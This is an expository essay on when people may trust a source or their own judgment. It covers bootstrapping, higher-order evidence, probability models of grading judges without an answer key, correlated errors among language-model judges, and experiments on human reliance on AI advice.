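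A reliabilist might reply that bootstrapping is itself unreliable, because it leads people to approve bad gauges as readily as good ones. But how unreliable it is depends on how many gauges are bad. In the hospital with ten drug programs, nine of them good, a pharmacist who bootstrapped would declare all ten reliable and be right about nine. Her success rate would be high, even though the method could never help her find the bad program. It seems better for the reliabilist to require people to test a method with a different one, as Roxanne would if she checked her gauge with a dipstick.

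Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the problem arises for reliabilism and any other theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable, including Burge's and Pryor's. Cohen imagines taking his son to buy a red table. The boy worries that the table might be white, with red lights shining on it. Cohen tells him not to worry, because the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it isn't a white table under red lights. This reasoning doesn't answer the boy's worry, because a white table under red lights would also look red.

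We could avoid such cases by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. But then nobody could learn anything by looking until they knew, without looking, that their eyesight was reliable. Cohen's problem is that a theory of knowledge seems to make knowledge either far too easy to acquire or impossible to begin acquiring.

People make Roxanne's mistake when they ask a chatbot whether its last answer was right and treat its "yes" as confirmation, because they have to trust the second answer to conclude that they could trust the first. Unlike a gauge, though, a chatbot sometimes retracts its answer when asked. Suppose researchers checked a chatbot's answers against a good textbook and found that, when users ask, it retracts 70% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Its "yes" would then be some evidence that an answer was right, because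 the researchers had compared its answers with the textbook. A user who doesn't know those figures can't get them by asking the chatbot.

### Bootstrapping with one's own faculties

Anyone can do with their eyes what Roxanne does with her gauge. A woman might list the times she seemed to see a tree, note that there was a tree each time, and conclude that her eyesight is reliable, even though she found out about the trees by looking.

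Alston agrees that this argument is circular but doesn't think the circularity makes it useless. If perception can justify beliefs without prior justification for thinking it reliable, as his kind of reliabilism allows, the woman is justified in accepting each item on her list and can then be justified in accepting the conclusion. The reasoning is consistent, but Roxanne could reason the same way about her gauge. So could someone who believes every horoscope she reads and marks each one as correct. Alston can say that the horoscope reader isn't justified in accepting the items on her list because horoscopes are unreliable, but she can't discover their unreliability from the list.

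These cases are a bigger problem for the strong reading than for the middle one. To support the self-assessment that the strong reading requires, the pharmacist might reconsider her past verdicts on programs, but she would agree with nearly all of them. She needs to check them against something else, such as what happened to the patients. But if the strong reading also covers her judgment of the patients' records, and then her judgment of whatever she checks those against, she will eventually have to rely on the very judgment she is trying to check.

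The middle reading doesn't require her to believe that her judgment is good, so she has no need to bootstrap that belief. A critic could still object that it allows her to. If she may rely on her judgment until she has a reason to doubt it, the critic could ask why she may not use it to check her own judgments and conclude that they were all correct. The best answer seems to be that being allowed to believe something is different from being allowed to count it as a test. Roxanne may believe that her tank is full, and perhaps even that the gauge is right today, without gaining any evidence that the gauge is reliable, because she would have concluded that it was right whatever it read. This answer is a little uncomfortable because ten correct readings would normally be good evidence of reliability, so a defender of the middle reading has to say that it matters how Roxanne came to believe they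 were correct.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Truetemp and Roxanne have no particular reason to think that their reasoning is poor, apart from whatever Truetemp ought to make of his odd thoughts. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) describes a pilot who does get such a reason. After some tricky calculations, she is confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. People with hypoxia often feel perfectly well, and some feel more confident than usual. Elga thinks she should now be much less confident in her calculations, even if the thin air has not affected her and the calculations are flawless.

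Philosophers call the news about the pilot's altitude higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines this as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, epistemic performance or evidential situation. The risk of hypoxia gives the pilot a reason to doubt how well she worked out the amount of fuel in the tanks, though it doesn't change that amount.

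Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, uses a logic puzzle to show how peculiar such evidence is. You have volunteered for an experiment, and while you drink a coffee the experimenters give you a practice question. All bulls are fierce, and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. What must be true? You correctly answer that Ferdinand is not a bull. They then tell you that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80 percent of people hopeless at puzzles like this without their noticing anything wrong. Christensen thinks you should lose most of your confidence, even if you are among the immune 20 percent. Anyone who doubts this can ask whether they would bet heavily on their answer, or prescribe a critical patient's dose based on similar reasoning without having a colleague check it.

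Yet your answer still follows logically from the puzzle after you learn about the coffee. Christensen concludes that you have to "bracket" your reasons, setting them at least partly aside, even though they are as good as reasons can be. Ordinary defeaters don't require this. Suppose a juror is sure from video footage that Jocko is a murderer. If he learns that Jocko has an identical twin, the footage no longer supports that conclusion so strongly, and everyone on the jury should think again. If he learns instead that he has been drugged, only he needs to think again, and the others can go on believing that Jocko did it even if they know about the drug.

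Higher-order evidence therefore works as we would expect on the middle reading. Another of Christensen's examples is a doctor who learns that she has been awake for 36 hours and becomes less confident in a diagnosis until she can recheck it. Likewise, a pharmacist who was that short of sleep when she read a program's validation study and approved the program should reread the study before relying on her verdict. A colleague who read it after a good night's sleep can rely on his own verdict, even if he knows about hers.

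### The cocky pilot

In *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015), ground control tells the pilot that people at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. A "cocky pilot" replies that she has gone through the reasoning and does have enough fuel. Since that is also what she concluded, she argues, this must be one of the times when a pilot gets it right.

She is checking her calculation against itself, as Roxanne checked her gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that by repeating this argument often enough, someone could build up a record of successes and declare herself reliable after all. To prevent this, many philosophers accept an independence principle, under which you may not use the reasoning in doubt to work out how likely you are to be right. The principle's scope is not always clear, because one piece of reasoning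 can be hard to separate from a person's other beliefs.

Some philosophers think that the pilot who calculated correctly should keep her belief. Brian Weatherson argues that a rule of good reasoning still applies to you when you have evidence that you broke it. If her readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, she should still believe it. This view distinguishes her from a pilot who miscalculated, whereas the middle reading treats them alike once they have heard the warning. But it may leave her thinking, "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't show that I have." Sophie Horowitz asks how such a pilot could explain having reached the truth, except by luck. If hypoxia kept her from changing her mind, she would even have to be grateful for it. The two pilots feel equally sure of themselves, and it would be alarming if either flew on without checking.

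The pilot could use a computer, which hypoxia doesn't affect. She would still have to enter the right figures and read the answer, and hypoxia might impair that too. But Elga's advice to be cautious applies mainly to tricky matters, and reading "enough fuel" on a screen is much easier than working it out. So she can have a good reason to doubt her own arithmetic and still be justified in accepting the computer's, provided she established before takeoff that the program was good. If she first assesses the program at that altitude, she has reason to doubt her assessment as well.

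The case gives less support to the strong reading. Elga describes a scholar who tossed a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford and went to Oxford. There he came to accept a philosophical distinction that he would have rejected at Harvard on the same evidence. If the universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each are less critical of arguments by their own prominent philosophers, Elga thinks the scholar has probably broken his own standards and should be less confident. If they teach different standards, and he has applied Oxford's perfectly, Elga thinks he has no special reason for doubt.

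The scholar may still feel uneasy, because he has no independent reason to think that Oxford's standards are the right ones. Elga answers that the same is true of everybody's standards. To conclude that the scholar shouldn't trust his, we would have to infer "no good reason" from "no independent reason", and a sceptic could use that inference against any belief. Elga doesn't claim to know how to block it. A defender of the strong reading makes a similar inference about the new pharmacist, who has no evidence either way about how well she judges programs. The pilot has evidence against her own judgment, so we can't infer from her case that the pharmacist's lack of evidence is just as bad.

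### Oneself as a thermometer

A pilot who lowers her confidence to match her chance of being right is treating her own mind rather like an instrument. Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) examines this idea. You treat another person as a thermometer when you use their beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts. If you treat yourself that way too, a disagreement between the two of you looks like two thermometers with different readings. You can't prefer your own reading unless you already had reason to think it more accurate.

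For some disagreements this seems right. An outsider who knew that the pharmacist had usually been wrong when she overrode her program would bet on the program in their next disagreement. The pharmacist seems to have no good reason to bet differently just because she is one of the thermometers. But when neither she nor the program has a known record, White's comparison seems to imply that she needs some reason to trust herself before she can side with her own view, which is close to the strong reading. White draws on probability to suggest that our position as thermometers may not be as bad as this makes it look.

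The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a rule from White's discussion. When you draw a conclusion from evidence, your confidence in that conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself beforehand. A pilot who learns that she is right 60 percent of the time, for example, should be 60 percent confident.

This rule has odd results. Suppose Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton reasons well and concludes that something is true, while Ana reasons badly and concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 percent of the time. Under the rule, each should be 60 percent confident in their own conclusion, and Anton's better reasoning makes no difference. Schoenfield objects that this makes it too easy to be rational. In a wide range of cases, people who justifiably expect to be reliable could reason as badly as they liked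 and still be rational in believing the result. For example, a hospital committee with an excellent record could misread a validation study and still be justified in approving the program.

The rule could instead tell people to be 60 percent confident in whatever the evidence really supports. That would work for Anton, but Ana would have to favour the opposite of what she concluded, with no way of knowing that she should. Schoenfield rejects both versions. The objection doesn't refute the strong reading, because its defenders say only that a justified belief in one's own trustworthiness is necessary, and they can add that one must also reason well. But the committee example shows how little such a belief can guarantee.

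The rule is not quite how people treat real instruments either. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the example of someone looking at a wall that may or may not be red. Let *p* be her confidence that it is red before she looks, and *r* the chance that her colour vision gets it right, whatever the wall's colour. If the wall looks red to her, her confidence should become

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

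If she learns that her colour vision is no better than a coin toss, *r* is 0.5 and the expression equals *p*. Someone who was 80 percent sure that the wall was red before she looked should go back to 80 percent. Under the simple rule she would drop to 50 percent, which ignores the evidence she had before looking.

This works well for eyesight, but reasoning is harder. Before take-off, the pilot can say that if the dials show certain figures, she will probably have enough fuel, whatever the thin air does to her brain. Once she is in the air, though, the state of her brain is supposed to greatly affect how confident she should be, given the same figures. Christensen describes a similar mismatch. On Sunday a scientist can be sure that a certain result on Monday would make her theory very likely, even if somebody drugs her coffee that morning. But if she gets the result on Monday and also learns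 about the drug, she shouldn't be so sure. In ordinary cases, people can work out in advance how they should respond to each piece of evidence, and then do so when it arrives. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* concludes that we can't coherently treat our reasoning as an instrument if the doubt is about what it is rational to believe, and suggests that the pilot's doubt may be of some other kind.

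One also cannot treat all of oneself this way. *Not just a truthometer* resists the idea that a person is only one more indicator of the truth, and recommends taking oneself seriously, though not too seriously. The pharmacist can treat her verdicts on programs as readings and look up how often they were right, but she has to decide what the record shows. If she treated that decision as a reading too, she would need to make another decision to use it.

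## What a probability model shows about judging a source

The pharmacist can't find out how often her verdicts were right without knowing the right verdicts. Suppose she has no record of them, and can only answer the same questions as the program and count how often they agree. Elementary probability shows how much she can learn about the program from this count, and what she has to assume about herself.

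Each question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether two medicines are safe together. The program is right with probability *a*. The pharmacist, who grades it against her own answers, is right with probability *g*. Their errors are independent, so learning that one of them got a question wrong tells you nothing about whether the other did. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. Their rate of agreement is therefore

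*ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*) = ½ + 2(*a* − ½)(*g* − ½).

If *a* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.8, both are right on 72 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 2 percent, so they agree on 74 percent.

If the pharmacist is only guessing, *g* is 0.5 and the last term disappears. She and the program then agree half the time whether the program is perfect or useless, so she learns nothing about the program, however many questions she works through.

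A grader who is slightly better than chance learns slowly. A pharmacist with *g* = 0.8 agrees 74 percent of the time with a program that is right 90 percent of the time, and 56 percent of the time with one that is right 60 percent of the time. With *g* = 0.55, the two agreement rates are 54 and 51 percent, and she needs over thirty times as many questions to tell the programs apart.

### What the grader has to assume about herself

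To work out the program's accuracy from the rate of agreement, the pharmacist runs the formula backwards:

*a* = ½ + (agreement − ½) / (2*g* − 1).

She has to choose a value for *g*, her own accuracy. If she correctly sets it at 0.8, an agreement rate of 0.74 implies that the program's accuracy is 0.9. If she treats her own answers as the answer key, she is setting *g* at 1, and she gets 0.74 because she counts her own mistakes against the program. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one language model's answers to grade others. The grading model underrated every model more accurate than itself, because it could not give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

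Underestimating her own accuracy also causes problems. If she enters 0.7, the program's accuracy comes out at 110 percent. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time can't agree with an independent source more than 70 percent of the time, so either she is more accurate than she thinks or their errors are not independent.

She needs a figure for her own accuracy only because she is grading the program against her own unaided answers, so that need doesn't show that the strong reading is right. If she instead tests the program on pairs of medicines whose effects doctors have already established, she only has to read the answers correctly. She can also bring in a third judge.

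### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose a trainee answers the same questions and is right 70 percent of the time. If all three make independent errors, the program and the pharmacist agree 74 percent of the time, the program and the trainee 66 percent, and the pharmacist and the trainee 62 percent. Someone who didn't know how accurate any of them was could work it out from these three rates.

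A judge's edge can be defined as twice their accuracy minus one, which is 0 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who is always right. In terms of edges, the formula is simply that twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of the two edges.

1. The three products are 0.48 for the program and the pharmacist, 0.32 for the program and the trainee, and 0.24 for the pharmacist and the trainee.
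2. Multiply the two products that involve the program and divide by the third. The other two edges cancel, leaving the square of the program's edge: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.
3. The program's edge is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.9.
4. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for the pharmacist and 0.4 for the trainee, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. In that case the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which produce the same rates of agreement. If all three judges reversed every answer, they would still agree on the same questions, so asking more questions of this kind cannot show which solution is correct.

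*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) settles it by assuming that most of the judges do better than chance. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), a method for combining the scores of several AI judges, similarly assumes that every judge's scores rise with the quality of what it is judging. For the pharmacist, knowing that any one of the three beats a coin toss is enough. She might know this about the trainee because he has passed his exams.

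The method therefore requires much less self-trust than the strong reading does. The pharmacist doesn't have to start with a justified belief that she judges well, and she ends up with an estimate of her own accuracy. A defender of the strong reading might welcome the method as a way to meet the requirement. The method isn't bootstrapping like Roxanne's with her fuel gauge, because the count could have shown that the pharmacist judges poorly. If she had been guessing, she would have agreed with each of the others only half the time.

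The method descends from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which presents a way to estimate how often doctors make errors in patients' records when nobody knows the true entry. In one application, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes the procedure. You guess the true answers, for instance by taking the majority view, and use the guesses to estimate each judge's error rates. Then you use those rates to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

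Two judges' answers are not enough to determine how accurate each judge is. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits 1 and 0.74. Walter and Irwig show why three judges are the minimum even when judges can have different error rates for the two answers. The unknowns are then two error rates per judge and the share of true yeses. With two judges, there are five unknowns, but the patterns of answers give only three independent numbers. With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

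Those separate error rates matter because agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. Suppose 95 percent of pairs of medicines are safe, and two programs always answer "safe". They agree every time, so the simple formula rates them both as perfect, although they miss every dangerous pair. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to methods that reduce the judges' answers to an agreement rate. Parisi and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging a judge's success rates on the two kinds of question. A program that always answers "safe" then scores 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

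### When the judges make the same mistakes

It is harder to justify assuming that sources err independently than assuming that at least one does better than chance. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. If the readers' errors were independent, the first and third each missed about a quarter of the real cases, and the second missed more than a third. The second reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may instead have made the same mistakes. With three readers, the estimates use all seven numbers that the readings provide, so none are left to test whether the errors were independent. A fourth reader would have left six numbers for that test.

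Sometimes you can tell there is a problem because the calculation gives an impossible result. If the pharmacist agreed with the program 85 percent of the time and with the trainee 85 percent of the time, but the program and the trainee agreed with each other only 70 percent of the time, her accuracy would come out at about 105 percent. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, counts this built-in warning as an advantage of grading judges by algebra, though not every problem produces an impossible result.

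In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses in 300 pairs from a dataset about safety. The models were right 71 percent of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 would mean no linear connection and 1 would mean that they always went wrong together. If every model had exactly this accuracy and every two models had this correlation, any two would agree about 84 percent of the time. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would then calculate the same accuracy for all three models, about 91 percent, and nothing about the figures would look suspicious.

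On an easier set of questions, the same models were right 92 percent of the time, but their errors were still correlated at 0.56. Frontier models from different companies shared their errors about as much as models from the same company. Kim and colleagues had earlier compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to make more similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

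Even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they agreed. Kohli estimates how many independent judges such a panel is worth by

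*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2. More judges of the same kind could never bring it above 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes made up at most 11 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

Agreement can still be useful despite these results. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges that did better than any of its members, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated accuracy without an answer key by combining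 agreement with logical constraints, such as that one item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on four real data sets.

Shared errors can also make the pharmacist distrust herself without good reason. Suppose she compares her answers with those of two programs, not knowing that they are the same product under different names. She and the programs are each right 80 percent of the time, and her errors are independent of theirs. The programs always agree with each other, and she agrees with each of them 68 percent of the time. The calculation therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for the programs and 68 percent for her. Something similar could happen to a person outnumbered by language models. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed where pupils had gone wrong in maths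 tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, the models' agreement with one another was between 0.76 and 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only between 0.52 and 0.60.

### Which answers to accept

An overall figure for the program's accuracy still doesn't tell the pharmacist which of its answers are right. For that she needs discrimination, the ability to tell a source's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the program is right 90 percent of the time, and she accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

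| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| She rejects | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Of the 84 answers she accepts, 81 are right, or about 96 percent. Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before she considers an answer, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. She is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so the odds that an accepted answer is right are 27 to 1. This ratio is one measure of her discrimination. Iizuka's very discerning user had a ratio of nine.

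Discrimination is different from caution. Someone who accepts every answer and someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each one both have a ratio of one, and 90 percent of the answers that either of them accepts will be right. The coin-tosser simply accepts half as many answers.

Nine of the 16 answers the pharmacist rejected were right. If she concludes that the opposite is true whenever she rejects an answer, she will be right on 81 + 7 = 88 questions, two fewer than if she had believed the program every time. She does better to ask a colleague to settle the questions where she rejects the program's answer. If the colleague is right on four in five of those 16, the total rises to about 94.

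The user benefits from her discrimination on the answers she accepts whether or not she has ever thought about it, as a reliabilist would expect. What she should do with the answers she rejects depends on how good her discrimination is, so knowing this helps her. Real users may not come close to a ratio of three, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Disagreeing with a better source

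Suppose the trainee, who is right 70 percent of the time, works out his own answer before looking at the program's. Their errors are again independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 63, only the program is right on 27, only the trainee is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on 34 questions, and the program is right on 27 of those, or about 79 percent.

The trainee should therefore side with the program whenever they disagree. He only needs to know that the program is more accurate than he is, not exactly how accurate he is. His own opinion is still useful, because when he agrees with the program, their answer is right about 95 percent of the time, so he can be more confident than when they disagree. If he followed Zagzebski's rule of preemption, he would choose the same answers but lose that information.

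If he believes that he is right 95 percent of the time, he will overrule the program whenever they disagree. He puts the chance that the program is right and he is wrong at 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance of the reverse at 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so when they disagree he gives the program only a 32 percent chance of being right. In fact he is right in only about one in five disagreements, and overruling the program every time lowers the accuracy of his final answers from the program's 90 percent to his own 70 percent.

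If he were as good as he thinks, he would disagree with the program on about 14 questions in 100, but he disagrees on 34. On the middle reading, this is a reason for doubt that he needs to deal with. But he can explain it away by keeping his figure of 95 percent for himself and running the agreement formula backwards, which implies that the program is right only 68 percent of the time. He can't tell from the two sets of answers alone whether he or the program is at fault. He can tell if he adds the pharmacist's answers, provided her errors are independent of theirs, because the three rates of agreement put him at 70 percent and the program at 90.

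His high opinion of himself might be justified, for example if he scored 95 percent in an exam that he had no reason to think was easier than the work. He would then satisfy the strong reading and still make his answers worse by overruling the program. Another trainee who has no opinion of his own accuracy and simply believes the program will be right 90 percent of the time.

### Starting from an opinion about the claim

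The pharmacist may have only one answer to go on, and no rates of agreement. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, consider what a person should believe when she doesn't know whether her source is reliable. They assume that the source is either fully reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have no connection with the truth. Most real sources are somewhere in between, but a person's uncertainty about which kind she has can represent this.

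Suppose the source says yes to a claim. Let *h* be the probability she gave the claim beforehand, *r* the probability she gave to the source's being reliable, and *c* the chance that a randomizer would say yes. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, discuss the simplest version of the model, in which the new probabilities are

claim true: *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*c*)

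source reliable: *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*c*).

With *r* and *c* both at 50 percent, a single yes has these effects:

| Claim's probability before | Claim's probability after | Probability that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% |

In the first row, an answer that surprises her makes her believe the claim more but trust the source much less. In the second, her trust doesn't change because *h* equals *c*, which means a reliable source was exactly as likely to say yes as a randomizer. Like the grader at chance, she learns nothing about the source from that answer.

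These formulas have no term for the quality of the pharmacist's own judgment. She uses her opinion of the claim without rating that opinion, which is all the weak reading requires. But her trust in the program now depends on her opinion, as it depended on her answers in the agreement model, and her opinion can mislead her in the same way. If she wrongly gives a true claim a probability of 10 percent, a reliable program's correct answer will cut her trust in the program from 50 to 17 percent.

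Bovens and Hartmann also compare a second yes from the same source with a yes from another, independent one, and find that the independent source is not always better. Suppose she gives the claim a probability of 50 percent, thinks each source has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and knows that a randomizer would say yes only 10 percent of the time. Two yeses from one source raise the claim's probability to about 96 percent, while one yes from each of two sources raises it to about 92 percent. Bovens and Hartmann explain that the single source does better here because a repeated yes is good evidence that it isn't a randomizer. This holds only if a randomizer would choose afresh each time, unlike a drug program with a mistake in its database.

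Merdes and colleagues simulated users who received ten reports from a source on a claim they had no prior view about, and who revised their opinions of both the claim and the source after each report. Some users followed a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others followed a model by Erik Olsson in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. Both groups did about as well as users who gave the source a fixed reliability of about two-thirds. None of the users handled a usually wrong source well, because they began by mildly trusting it and so took its consistent falsehoods for truths. In Olsson's model, a user who starts exactly neutral about the source can't learn anything from it.

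Those users had the same difficulty as the pharmacist with her two solutions, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. No one can tell from consistency alone whether the answers are right or reversed, so people have to start with some trust or get outside information. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare judging a source by one's expectations with judging it by how its past claims turned out. If the pharmacist can find out what happened to the patients, she needs neither a figure for her own accuracy in answering the questions nor a panel of independent judges. She does need enough patients, because if a combination harms one person in a hundred, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of fifty patients who take it will be harmed.

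## Experiments and surveys on self-confidence and reliance on AI

The pharmacist in the probability model accepted 90 percent of her program's right answers and only 30 percent of its wrong ones, but those figures were illustrative. Psychologists have tested how well real people accept a machine's right answers and reject its wrong ones, and whether people who feel sure of themselves rely on machines less.

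That second question is about what causes people to rely on a machine, and its answer can't settle when they are justified in doing so. Even if experiments showed that everyone consults their self-confidence before accepting a computer's answer, it wouldn't follow that they have to. The strong reading could also still be true if nobody did so, in which case most people's beliefs about computer outputs would be unjustified.

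Experiments can still bear on justification indirectly. The strong reading requires a self-assessment that many people can support with little more than a feeling of confidence. If confident people judge a source no better than hesitant people do, that feeling is poor support. On the middle reading, evidence that people in one's own position judge badly may be a reason for doubt that one needs to answer.

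### Choosing between the machine and oneself

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee and Neville Moray, 1994) describes four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant. The operators could leave parts of the plant to automatic controllers or take over by hand, and they rated both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control otherwise.

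Trust in a machine is not enough to predict whether someone will use it. An operator who trusts a controller a lot may still switch it off if she trusts herself more, and one who trusts it little may leave it on because she thinks she would do worse.

The operators rated how well they could run the plant, not how well they could judge the controllers. Someone might run the plant poorly but be quick to notice that a controller is failing. The strong reading concerns the ability to judge the controllers, but most later studies have measured people's confidence in doing the task themselves.

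### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people can judge a source. Each of 301 American adults saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, and usually its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and others saw trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all several generations old. The researchers chose many questions that were hard for the models, so the models answered 50 to 63 percent correctly.

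Discrimination is how often a participant gave a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen right answer from the model than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60 percent, depending on the model. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 75 and 78 percent. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' likely mistakes that the explanations failed to convey.

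The pharmacist in the probability model would score 80 percent on this measure, if a tie counts as half. Suppose a less discerning user either accepts or rejects each answer, scores 59 percent, and accepts 90 percent of the right answers. She must then accept 72 percent of the wrong ones. If the program is right 90 percent of the time, about 92 percent of the answers she accepts will be right, barely more than the 90 percent she would get by accepting every answer.

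Participants also estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each subject. Among those who saw GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half right scored 60.0 percent for discrimination, and the others scored 57.9 percent. Steyvers and colleagues found no good evidence that this difference was more than chance, and they found no effect of expertise among participants who saw PaLM 2's answers either. People who thought they knew a subject were apparently no better at spotting a model's mistakes in it.

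This raises a difficulty for anyone who bases belief in her own judgment on feeling knowledgeable. But few of these participants were experts. The median estimate of the share of questions they could answer correctly ranged from 30 to 45 percent, depending on the subject. We can therefore infer little from the result about a pharmacist who knows pharmacology.

After rating the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by accepting its answers.

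In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. People rated answers that began "I am not sure" as less likely to be correct, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability.

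The source had given the participants better cues, without their becoming more expert or forming a better opinion of themselves. Discrimination therefore depends partly on the source, not just on the user. The matched wording didn't make the participants' own answers more accurate, though, because they had no better answer to replace one they doubted.

### Picking up confidence from a machine

People who use their self-confidence to decide when to defer to a machine need that confidence to be independent of the machine. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that it may not be. The study asked 270 Americans to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each prediction as a percentage.

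The AI system was right on 80 percent of its predictions, and its average confidence was 80.4 percent. Participants working alone answered about 64 percent of questions correctly. When they worked with the system, their average confidence moved closer to its average, and stayed closer after they went back to working alone. They seem to have picked up a general level of confidence from earlier questions rather than copying the system's figure for each one, because they stated their own confidence before seeing that figure.

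It made no detectable difference whether the AI system advised participants, worked with them as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. Li and colleagues suggest that people imitate a machine's confidence, as earlier studies found they do with each other's.

The participants did not become more accurate. During the middle round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI system. If their confidence moved towards the system's, it would move further from their own accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64 percent of the time becomes more overconfident if her confidence rises from 72 to 77 percent. Another 25 participants were overconfident and more confident than the system, so moving towards its confidence level would bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

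In the first round, more confident people were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 in the second round and 0.03 in the third. Li and colleagues could not distinguish either of these later correlations from zero. This suggests that using the system weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, but the first correlation was already small, and some of the drop could be chance.

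Philosophers who compare a person to a thermometer assume that she can read her own confidence and compare it with the other instrument's. These results suggest that her confidence drifts towards the other instrument's. A pharmacist might notice that she feels as sure as her program sounds and take this as two independent signs that she is right, when some of her confidence came from the program.

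Gaining confidence from a confident AI system can also make people rely on it less. When the system acted as an adviser, participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly were more likely to reject its correct predictions and less likely to adopt its wrong ones. Li and colleagues explain that most of these participants had become overconfident and so stuck to their own answers.

Half of the participants learned after every prediction whether it was right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI system's, and in the last round it was no longer reliably closer than at the start.

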